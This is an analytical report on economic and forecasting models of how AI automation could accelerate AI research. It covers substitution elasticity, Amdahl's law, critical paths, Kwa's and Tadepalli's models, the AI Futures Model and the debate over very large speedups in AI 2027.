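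A *constant-elasticity production function* is a formula for total output in which σ stays the same however cheap a step becomes. If people divide their time in the best possible way, it gives a speedup of

S = ((1 − f) + f·r^(1 − σ))^(−1/(1 − σ)).

When σ is 0, this is the formula we have used so far. As σ approaches 1, S approaches (1/r)^f. For the researchers who read a hundred times faster, the speedup is 1.11 when σ is 0, 1.21 at 0.5 and 1.58 at 1.

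The speedup is still an average of the step speedups, weighted by baseline effort, but σ determines which kind of average. It is the harmonic mean when σ is 0, the geometric mean when σ is 1 and the ordinary average when σ is 2. The ordinary average of 50.5 was far too high for the 200-hour project, but it would be correct if people could substitute between the project's two halves with a σ of 2.

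The choice of σ also affects estimates for the whole economy. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) discusses a calculation that assumes AI brings an 80% cut in the time needed for tasks that make up about 11% of total work. Output rises by around 17% if σ is 1, but by less than 10% with fixed proportions. METR thinks the 17% figure may be too high even if σ is 1, because the time savings come from requests people made to Claude, which may not represent the wider groups of tasks they belong to.

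### The ceiling with unlimited AI labour

Substitution also raises the ceiling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derived the new ceiling from a model in which AI research consists of many tasks with equal baseline effort. AI can do a share f of them, only people can do the rest, and σ lies between 0 and 1. The derivation has four steps:

1. Take each task's output relative to its baseline level and raise it to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Total research output is the average of these numbers, raised to the power σ/(σ − 1).
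2. With unlimited AI labour, the output of every automated task grows without bound. Since (σ − 1)/σ is negative, the contribution of these tasks to the average shrinks to zero.
3. All the researchers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour as before.
4. The average is then (1 − f)^(1/σ), and raising it to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives S = (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

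With σ at 0, the ceiling is the familiar 1/(1 − f). With a higher σ, it is that value raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), so a modest change in σ changes the ceiling greatly. If f is 0.9, the ceiling is 10 with σ at 0, about 32 with σ at one third and about 366 with σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

The ceiling of 366 is the product of two effects. First, people who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining tenth, which then gets ten times as much labour. This effect is the same for any σ, and it is the only one when tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Second, when σ is 0.61, abundant automated work partly makes up for scarce human work, which multiplies the result by a further 37. This is perhaps because running many more experiments partly compensates for less careful thought about which ones to run.

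But a laboratory approaches the higher ceilings only if automated work takes almost no effort. The table gives the speedup with 90% of the work automated.

| σ | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.001 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 6.3 | 18.7 | 27.8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 27.7 | 60.6 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 7.1 | 35.2 | 108 | 366 |
| 0.83 | 7.6 | 51.7 | 305 | about 760,000 |

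When automated steps still take a tenth of their old effort (r = 0.1), σ has little effect on the speedup. The speedup can't exceed 1/r, or 10, for any σ, and the values in the r = 0.1 column differ by less than half. Only the r = 0 column ranges from a speedup of ten to one of hundreds of thousands as σ changes. With σ at 0.61, even an r of 0.001 gives less than a third of the ceiling.

Tadepalli's model has a similar limit, set by the supply of AI labour. However many tasks AI can do, the speedup can't exceed the total of human and AI labour divided by human labour alone. A speedup of 366 would therefore need at least 365 times as much AI labour as human labour, and with exactly that much, the model gives a speedup of about 141. If there is only nine times as much AI labour as human labour, the speedup reaches 10 when AI can do 90% of the tasks. Automating more tasks then adds nothing,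 because the same computing power is spread over more of them. Tadepalli uses both limits to work out when AI progress could keep accelerating by itself.

### How little is known about σ

Tadepalli says there is no estimate of σ for AI research tasks. His 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Two other models of economic growth use 0.5 and 0.67. All three values are based on estimates of how readily capital replaces labour across an economy, which may be a poor guide to how readily extra code replaces good judgement in a laboratory.

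Whitfill and Wu provide the closest measurements, from a study of substitution between computing power and research labour. When they counted all the computing power used for research, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean the two are easily interchangeable. When they counted only the power needed for experiments at the largest scale, they got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tadepalli points out that even these figures are indirect, because they concern the computers that run experiments, while his σ concerns AI systems that do researchers' work.

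Tadepalli therefore allows any σ from 0 to 0.83. With f at 0.9, the ceiling could be anywhere between 10 and about 760,000. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no ceiling. A forecast that relies on the ceiling for unlimited AI labour depends mainly on a number that nobody has measured. Even a good estimate from today's research might not help, because σ may change when a task becomes a thousand times cheaper.

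Uncertainty about σ matters less when measuring a speedup that has already happened. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of researchers' time at Anthropic and that the company now produces eight times as much code of the same quality. With σ at 1, these assumptions give a speedup of √8, or 2.83. For σ between 0.5 and 2, the speedup stays between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the range is 2.33 to 2.66.

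METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains this as two effects that nearly cancel. With σ at 0.5, researchers move time away from coding, so coding must have become about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. But the extra code is worth relatively little, because other work now limits the research. With σ at 2, researchers spend more time coding, so coding only needs to be 4.8 times faster, and the extra code is worth more.

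σ has little effect on Kwa's estimate for today's researchers, which uses an eightfold increase in code, but the same method would give far less certain answers for much larger increases. If a laboratory produced a hundred times as much code, the calculation would give a speedup of 3.8 with σ at 0.5 and 26 with σ at 2.

### Bottlenecks across whole fields of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) modelled how AI might speed up research in any field, from drug design to software. (The model of weak links is by a different economist, Charles Jones.) In the model, a laboratory with a fixed budget buys human labour and machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. People can do all the research tasks, but machines can do only some. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well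 they do them and how strongly weak tasks hold back the rest.

In most of his examples, Jones sets the last of these to a value equivalent to a σ of 0.5. The formula for better machines then has the same form as the one above, with the machines' share of research spending in place of f. Jones puts this share at about a third, based on American and OECD figures, although it includes buildings and materials that AI can't replace. The table shows how much faster progress becomes if the machines in question become infinitely productive.

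| What changes | With σ at 0.5 | With fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the existing machine tasks improve | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All existing machine tasks improve | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| They also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 | 2 |
| They also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 | 15 |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. To make progress ten times faster with σ at 0.5, AI has to take over about half of the tasks that people still do, however good it is at them. If it takes on 60% of those tasks, machines need to become roughly a hundred times as productive, while at 80% about ten times is enough. A field that consists almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, could therefore speed up greatly, while particle physics would still be limited by its accelerators.

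The evidence for a σ of about 0.5 comes from earlier work by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who compared the members of research teams with the impact of the teams' work across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Weak inputs held back strong ones in every field, and 0.5 was roughly the typical value. This is better evidence than a figure borrowed from the whole economy, but the inputs that varied were people, so it doesn't establish how research responds when a machine does one task a million times better than before.

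Jones therefore adds two informal tests: whether a single failed task would ruin the whole result, as it can in rocket design, and whether progress took off when an important task became vastly cheaper in the past. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was a huge advance on one part of drug design, but in Jones's judgement did not by itself speed up the whole process very much. In particle physics, computers took over enormous calculations, yet people still do a large share of the important tasks. New tools can also create work for people, which keeps f lower than the list of old tasks would suggest.

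Jones cites Amdahl's law as a further example of his central value for the elasticity of substitution, σ = 0.5, because the law combines speeds as a harmonic mean. This is correct only if nobody changes what they work on. When σ is 0.5 and people stay at their old tasks, the ceiling on the speedup is Amdahl's 1/(1 − f). If they move to the tasks that delay the rest, the ceiling rises to 1/(1 − f)², which is 100 instead of 10 when f is 0.9. In a process with fixed proportions, people have to move even to reach Amdahl's ceiling.

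Bottlenecks can also occur across fields, as well as within them. Even if AI made some fields ten times faster, Jones expects the slower ones to hold back the whole economy, just as slow tasks hold back a field.

### Work that happens at the same time

When steps overlap, a project takes less time than its steps added together. Suppose one group writes the code for training a model in six days while another prepares the data in four. Training can't start until both have finished, so these two steps take six days of elapsed time and ten days of effort.

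If AI cuts the coding to one day, the total effort falls from ten days to five. The formula correctly gives a speedup of 2 for effort, with f at 0.6 and r at one sixth. But the team still has to wait four days for the data, so training starts only 1.5 times sooner, and it would start no sooner even if the coding took no time.

Elapsed time is the length of the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Coding was on the critical path until it took less than four days, when data preparation took its place. Speeding up a step that isn't on the path reduces effort but not elapsed time. If AI had eliminated the work of data preparation but not sped up coding, total effort would have fallen by 40%, but training would have started on the same day.

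The formula can also underestimate the time saved. If AI cuts the coding only from six days to four, total effort falls from ten days to eight, a speedup of 1.25. But training starts after four days instead of six, again a speedup of 1.5. All the effort saved was on the critical path, so elapsed time fell by a larger proportion than total effort.

Wang makes this point about chip design, where a faster tool for generating designs may not shorten the elapsed time if the designs were already finished in time for a mandatory review. Wang therefore recommends recording when each task starts and ends and which tasks depend on it, because the critical path can't be worked out from the total time spent with each tool.

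Shared reviewers add another constraint. Suppose AI agents produce 40 candidate designs a day, a quick filter passes ten of them, and a reviewer needs half a day for each. Four reviewers can finish only eight designs a day, so the queue grows by two a day, and producing candidates faster makes it grow faster. Wang's general condition for avoiding this is that the work arriving each day must be less than the reviewers can do. This condition is a simplification, because reviewers differ and some designs have to wait for others.

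Running several AI agents at once also shortens elapsed time, because one person can instruct a second agent while the first is working. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) suggests that this may have contributed to the higher time savings of some staff. The person's attention then becomes the limit. If each task needs 15 minutes of attention, one person can handle at most four tasks an hour, however many agents are available.

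### Using faster tools on larger projects

A laboratory may also use the time it saves to attempt something bigger. In parallel computing, this approach produced larger speedups than was widely expected. In 1986, Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could design a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel computer than on a single processor. Denning (1988) wrote in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that the offer amounted to assuming that at least half a percent of any practical program is sequential work. In 1988, Gustafson reported speedups more than five times Karp's figure on problems that had been enlarged to match the machine.

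Computer scientists call the earlier formula for shares of time measured after automation, (1 − g) + g/r, *Gustafson's law*.

Suppose the researchers in the opening example still spend a hundred days working, but on a larger project. If the step they do themselves takes ten days whatever the project's size, they have ninety days for automated work, which would have taken 900 days without AI. The whole project would have taken 910 days, so the speedup is 9.1 instead of 5.3.

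Amdahl's formula gives the same result when f is calculated for the larger project, as Shi found for Gustafson's programs. Here f is 900/910, or 0.989, and S is again 9.1.

Whether research works this way depends on how the human steps grow with the size of the project. Choosing a research question may take as long for ten experiments as for a hundred, but interpreting the results probably won't. If the human steps grew in proportion to the project, the researchers could still manage only 5.3 times as much in a hundred days. If they grew with the square root of the amount of automated work, the researchers could manage about 7.5 times as much.

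The calculation also measures the amount of work done, not its value. A project with ten times as many experiments may be only slightly more informative, especially if the researchers had already chosen the most promising ones. The larger project still takes the full hundred days, so the 9.1 figure can't be used to predict when the next AI system will arrive.

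## Forecasting models in which the automated share grows

A forecaster predicting when successive AI systems will arrive can't treat f as fixed, because each new system can take over more of the research, which should bring its successor sooner. Several forecasting models therefore make the speedup formula part of a feedback loop, in which better AI raises f, a higher f increases researchers' output, and that output improves AI.

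The simplest of these models is by Thomas Kwa, who also estimated the speedup of Anthropic's researchers. It appears in METR's February 2026 note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it. He started from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and cut the number of parameters from 33 to eight.

### Kwa's loop

The model goes round in five steps:

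1. AI takes over a share f of the research tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain. Each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as before. Kwa allows no substitution between tasks and assumes that nobody ever has to wait for the AI, so this *labour multiplier* is the speedup formula with r at 0.
2. Labour and computing power together produce research output, R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ. Here L is the number of researchers, C is computing power, and α and ζ are constants.
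3. Research improves the software. If A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power, then A grows at a rate of R/A^β. The constant β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β at 0.5, software that is a hundred times as efficient needs ten times as much research to keep improving at the same percentage rate.
4. Efficiency times computing power gives *effective compute*, E = A × C.
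5. As E grows, AI can do more of the tasks, so f rises along an S-shaped curve, and the loop starts again.

Kwa drew the constants at random from ranges that he calls educated guesses. He put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a labour multiplier between 1.33 and 2, and assumed that software was then improving fivefold a year. In the model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly. In the median simulation, f passes 0.99 in 2032. The note gives the date as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another, but the inputs are so rough that the difference hardly matters.

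### What the S-curve implies

Kwa's S-curve is the logistic function,

f = 1/(1 + (H/E)^v),

where H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how steeply the curve rises. Subtracting f from 1 gives

1 − f = 1/(1 + (E/H)^v),

and therefore

1/(1 − f) = 1 + (E/H)^v.

The labour multiplier is 1 plus a power of effective compute. Although f levels off just below 1, the multiplier never does.

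Kwa's range for v is about 0.24 to 0.67. With v at 0.35, near the middle of his assumptions, going from 50% to 73% automation takes about 17 times as much effective compute. Once f is close to 1, every tenfold increase in effective compute makes the labour multiplier 2.2 times as large, which cuts the work left to people by more than half. Kwa chose the logistic function partly because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1. It also fits his intuition that once AI does most of the research, each further gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of what is left.

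The 2032 date can be checked by hand with the formula. If f was 0.375 in January 2026, the multiplier was 1.6 and the power term was 0.6. At 99% automation the power term is 99, which is 165 times as large. With v at 0.35, this takes about two million times as much effective compute. If software keeps improving fivefold a year and computing power grows as Kwa assumes, effective compute grows 13-fold a year until 2029 and about tenfold a year after that. It then reaches the required level around the start of 2032. The full model gives a slightly later date because the pace of software progress changes over time.

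Two of the constants, v and β, affect the date most. Kwa found that a pessimistic value for only one of them leaves the median before or close to 2036, so a later median requires pessimistic values for both. His colleague David Rein would rule out roughly the faster half of the range for v. Kwa wanted to test the model on earlier data but thought this was probably not feasible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. The model's most important curve therefore depends on one guessed starting point and an assumed slope.

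### How computing power dampens the gain

A large labour multiplier has a much smaller effect on research output, because the model raises the multiplier to an exponent α, which Kwa's assumptions put between about 0.1 and 0.35. The exponent is below 1 because, as in Greenblatt's model, research also needs computing power and extra people partly duplicate each other's work. With α at 0.25, automating 90% of the work multiplies labour by 10 but output by only 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Automating 99% multiplies labour by 100 and output by about 3.2. At the start of 2026, when Kwa's multiplier was between 1.33 and 2, AI would have raised research output by 7% to 19% with the same α.

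The assumption that r is 0 also matters, though Kwa's note doesn't examine what happens without it. If automated tasks still take a twentieth of their old human effort, for instructions and checks, then r is 0.05. The labour multiplier is then 1/((1 − f) + 0.05f), which can't exceed 20.

| Automated share f | Labour multiplier, r = 0 | Research output, r = 0 | Labour multiplier, r = 0.05 | Research output, r = 0.05 |
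|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.78 | 6.9 | 1.62 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.16 | 16.8 | 2.02 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5.62 | 19.6 | 2.10 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 20 | 2.11 |

Automation now raises output by a factor of at most about 2.1, however much of the research AI takes over. Doubling output requires an f of 0.94 if r is 0, and 0.99 if r is 0.05.

This would probably not change Kwa's date for 99% automation by much. Until f reaches 0.9, the residual effort reduces research output by less than a tenth, and by then automation is most of the way to 99%. It would also have little effect on his forecast that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. With α at 0.25 and ζ at 0.65, both within his ranges, the growth in computing power alone raises output about 90-fold by then. Hiring roughly doubles it, and automating 99% of the work raises it a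 further 2.8-fold, to almost 500 times. With r at 0.05, automation contributes at most a factor of 1.9, and the total is still about 330. In his note for METR, Kwa also observed that computing power has a larger effect on research output than labour does. Most of the forecast growth comes from buying computers, although the headline concerns automation, so doubts about whether companies can keep buying them are a better reason to question the forecast than concerns about r.

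The labour exponent of 0.25 is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Anthropic. METR's assessment of October 2026 implied that AI had made the company's research roughly 2.2 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, which he applied to people working faster and not to larger numbers of people, that speedup requires an f of at least 0.76. With an exponent of 0.25, it requires a labour multiplier of 23 and an f of 0.96. Kwa's central assumptions would put f at about 0.54 by that date. An f of 0.96 is difficult to believe when Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research, so either 0.25 is too low or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thought.

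### Models in which automation can finish

Kwa's approach goes back to the compute-centric model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute separates AI that can do 20% of them from AI that can do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, as in Kwa's loop. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's settings originally gave 2040 as the date for AI that could do everything. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the same model with newer data gives dates about a decade earlier, in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

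The AI Futures Project set its requirement differently. It extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, until it was long enough for an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Its model covers coding separately from *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Several of its assumptions about automation differ from Kwa's:

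- **Substitution.** Coding tasks can partly replace each other, with a σ of one third, which at f = 0.9 raises the ceiling on the labour multiplier from 10 to 32. In Kwa's formula with α at 0.25, research output would then rise 2.4-fold instead of 1.8-fold.
- **Residual effort.** AI does a newly automated task only somewhat faster than people did and speeds up later. The tasks therefore begin with an r well above 0, which makes the early gains smaller than in Kwa's model.
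- **Completion.** The S-curve for coding levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so at some level of effective compute AI can do all the coding. After that, no human coding remains to hold the project back.
- **Computing power.** Labour and computing power complement each other slightly more than in Kwa's model, so even unlimited coding can't produce unlimited progress.

The 105% figure, which Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary, has a large effect. A curve that levels off at 105% reaches 100% when the power term (E/H)^v is 20. At that point, an ordinary S-curve with the same constants has only reached 95%, and it never reaches 100%. Going from 95% to 99% takes roughly a hundred times as much effective compute, or about two years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. A forecaster who allows completion will therefore predict an earlier end to human coding than one who doesn't, even if they agree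 on everything observable today. A few years of data from the lower part of the curve wouldn't show which of them is right.

In Kwa's model, the last human tasks always matter, but in the AI Futures Model, coding eventually has no human tasks left, and the shortage of computing power for experiments becomes the limit on research. The AI Futures Project expects further improvements in coding to matter less and less after that. Acceleration then comes mainly from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. Kwa's model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't describe how fast AI would improve once it surpasses the best researchers.

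Despite these differences, the dates are similar. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its developers. Lifland moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The group's previous model, from the time of its scenario *AI 2027*, gave dates three to five years earlier, largely because it assumed bigger speedups before full automation. Kwa takes the similarity as a sign that the conclusions hold in a simpler model. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because he based his model on the group's, asked around for similar guesses, and forecast a different milestone. In the larger model, changing only the parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

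### When the loop sustains itself

Both models include a growing supply of computing power. AI progress would have a harder time continuing to accelerate if computing power and the number of researchers stopped growing, because only better software would then drive further improvement.

In Kwa's model, software progress would not accelerate. Doubling the software's efficiency raises the labour multiplier by a factor of at most 2^v, and therefore research output by at most 2^(αv), but it also makes the next improvement 2^β times harder. Progress can accelerate only if αv exceeds β. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the software's growth rate falls in every case.

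Tadepalli, whose model also provided the ceiling for unlimited AI labour, reaches a less definite answer. He separates improvements in AI's *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, from improvements in its *efficiency*, how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. As in Kwa's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but acceleration can sustain itself if the human share shrinks fast enough.

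Both kinds of improvement are necessary. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do new tasks, the human tasks soon set the limit. The laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more work if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, which Tadepalli compares to an economy whose population has stopped growing.

He turns this into two ratios, both of which have to exceed 1:

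- Efficiency returns = (growth rate of efficiency)/(growth rate of research effort)
- Capability returns = (rate at which 1 − f shrinks)/((1 − σ) × (growth rate of research effort))

The growth of research effort is in the denominator because ideas get harder to find, and in the past laboratories needed ever more researchers to keep progress steady. If each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of AI labour, the improvement is enough to produce the next doubling, and progress speeds up. The factor 1 − σ makes the capability condition easier to meet when tasks can partly replace each other.

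Tadepalli estimated efficiency growth by averaging four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The result was 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. Research staff at the leading laboratories grew at 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks and how long they take. Tadepalli assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and used the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. The capability returns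 come to 3.45, well above the threshold.

He then let all the inputs vary within their ranges and drew 200,000 combinations:

| Which conditions hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of a runaway acceleration. The draws come from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and that evidence describes past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, as it was in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined.

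The capability estimate may be less certain than its margin of error implies. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured times take more than four hours, and those 15 determine how quickly the remaining work shrinks. Real research also often lacks the clear goals and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. If the estimate is right and the growth of computing power continues, the share of research left to people falls about twelvefold a year, compared with little more than twofold in Kwa's model. On Tadepalli's figures, a laboratory that had automated half of its research would have automated 96% a year later, which doesn't resemble what AI companies have reported.

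At Kwa's slower pace, where software alone improves fivefold a year and v is 0.35, the capability returns fall to about 1.7 if σ is 0.61, as Tadepalli assumes. If σ is 0, as Kwa assumes, they fall to about 0.65 and the condition fails. The capability condition is safely met only if AI is automating research as fast as the test tasks suggest or if research tasks can replace each other fairly well, and nobody has measured either.

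The efficiency condition depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli's baseline counts only people. If computing power for experiments counts as well, research effort has grown at about 1.15 a year, and the efficiency returns fall to 0.8. He included that growth rate only as the top of his range because his model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments use. This explains much of the disagreement with Kwa. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no additional computers for their experiments, its progress would slow down in Kwa's model but accelerate in Tadepalli's if both ratios were above 1.

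### How the two margins relate to f and r

Capability corresponds closely to f, and higher efficiency has some of the same effect as a lower r, but the match is inexact in several ways.

The share f counts only the work AI has actually taken over, so it may lag behind capability if a laboratory doesn't use everything its systems can do. The time horizon also refers to tasks that AI completes only half the time. For a task at that limit, redoing the failures adds 0.5 to r, in addition to the effort of writing instructions and checking the result. Tadepalli replies that horizons for 50% and 80% success have grown at the same rate, and only the growth rate enters his condition. That answers the objection for f but not for r, because a person still has to deal with the failures.

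The residual ratio r measures human effort, such as instructing an AI system and reviewing its work, whereas Tadepalli's efficiency measures computing power. The two partly overlap because Tadepalli counts better output as a gain in efficiency, and better output takes less time to review. Using less computing power to produce the same output doesn't shorten the review. If each automated task always needs some minimum of human attention, r has a floor, and the speedup can't exceed 1/r. Research output would then stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow down however efficient the AI became. Tadepalli's model has no such floor, and his two conditions would not be sufficient if it did.

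In his model, people and AI also work at the same time, so a project takes as long as the slower of the two, whereas the formula adds their times. Suppose tasks must be done in fixed proportions, AI can do 90% of them, and the laboratory has nine times as much AI labour as human labour. People and AI each finish their part in a tenth of the old time, so the speedup is 10. If the AI's working time is counted as residual effort, with r equal to one ninth, the formula adds the two times and gives a speedup of 5. The two speedups never differ by more than a factor of two, because the sum of two times is at most twice the longer one.

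### A threshold of 15% per capability point

Tadepalli needed an estimate of f to calculate his second ratio. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoided this by asking directly how much research improves when AI does. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself in their model if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

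1. **The return to research**, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is 1.
2. **The response of research to capability**, or the proportional increase in research effort that one more point on the index brings. This is the unknown.
3. **The response of capability to algorithms**, or how many points a given improvement in algorithms adds. Based on how the index rises with training compute, they put this at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points.

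The product exceeds 1 if the unknown exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this with the survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Mythos Preview. They assumed that AI had given researchers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

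The 9% probably overestimates the average. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure very likely overstates the gain, and that research speeds up by less than the researchers do. If AI had made staff only 1.55 times as fast, as Greenblatt guessed, the gain would be less than 3% per point. The calculation also combines a survey about one model with the score of another.

The current gain per point may nevertheless be higher than the average since 2025, because a point is worth more when AI already does much of the work. Anthropic's staff later rated themselves 12 times as productive, twice their figure for a model from a few months before. A doubling between two models less than 4.5 points apart would exceed the threshold. Those ratings are very weak evidence, but they illustrate how the recent gain could be much higher than the 9% average. Cunningham and colleagues also expect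 the gain per point to increase.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the observed 9%. One cited estimate has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. If algorithms improve only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

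Raising research output by 15% per index point requires automating a large share of the work still left to people. If r is 0 and output grows with the labour multiplier to the power 0.25, as in the earlier calculation, the multiplier has to rise by 75% per point. That means automating more than 40% of the remaining work each time. With an exponent of 0.55, the share is about 22%. If r were 0.05, even automating these shares would stop being enough as f neared 1, because the labour multiplier couldn't exceed 20.

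Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, describe the calibration in a note for METR as "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper also describes how such an acceleration might start and then stop. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve the algorithms for only one of them. Total compute is the sum of what each process uses, so Amdahl's law applies, and further cuts to one process's compute soon achieve almost nothing. The growth spurt then ends unless AI learns to improve the other process as well.

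## The dispute over very large speedups

Under the formula, a speedup of 250 leaves 0.4% of the baseline effort for the steps left to people and any effort the automated steps still take. A speedup of 2,000 leaves 0.05%. For a project that used to take 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, that is eight hours and one hour respectively. The one hour would have to cover all the decisions people still make, the instructions they write and the results they check.

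Some forecasters have predicted speedups of this size. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass human researchers within a year. In a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided this development into four milestones and gave each a progress multiplier. The last column of the table shows how much of the baseline effort would remain at a multiplier of S.

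| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years to the next milestone without AI help | Baseline effort left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | 0.05% |

A superhuman coder matches the best human coder on the coding tasks in AI research, works 30 times as fast, and runs as 30 copies for every researcher at the company. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard across all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the typical human researcher. Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

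The years are median estimates for human researchers with a fixed supply of computing power. They add up to 118 years, which the multipliers reduce to about 13 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that they were very uncertain, and their 80% interval for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also applied Amdahl's reasoning. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. At that coding speed (r = 0.01), the formula gives a speedup of 5 only if coding takes 81% of the baseline effort. If it takes half, the speedup is 1.98. They reached 5 by also counting other benefits, such as moving resources between projects more flexibly.

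### Newman's objection

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the AI blogger Steve Newman objected to the larger multipliers. Besides running experiments, AI researchers collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. In Newman's experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. He called a forecast of a 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection", meaning that it assumes everything will go right.

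In the discussion below the post, he gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives almost no help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

The limit of 100 applies in the most favourable case, in which the ten activities are as small as possible and all the others take no time. If all 200 took equal effort, the ten would make up 5% of the work and the limit would be 20. If, in addition, AI did the 40 activities only ten times faster, the speedup would be 14. A single unaided activity making up 0.1% of the work would rule out a speedup of 2,000.

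Newman was answering a reader who thought that Amdahl's law might favour AI. Suppose 199 activities take people a year each and one takes them a hundred years. If all the activities run at the same time, an AI that did the long one a hundred times faster and some of the others at half speed would finish in two years instead of a hundred. The AI would save at most 99 of 299 years if the activities had to follow one another. Newman replied that no single activity holds back AI research in this way.

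### Choosing better experiments

The *AI 2027* forecasters had anticipated part of the objection. In a passage Newman quoted, they imagined an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up the work of carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. They argued that progress could still more than double.

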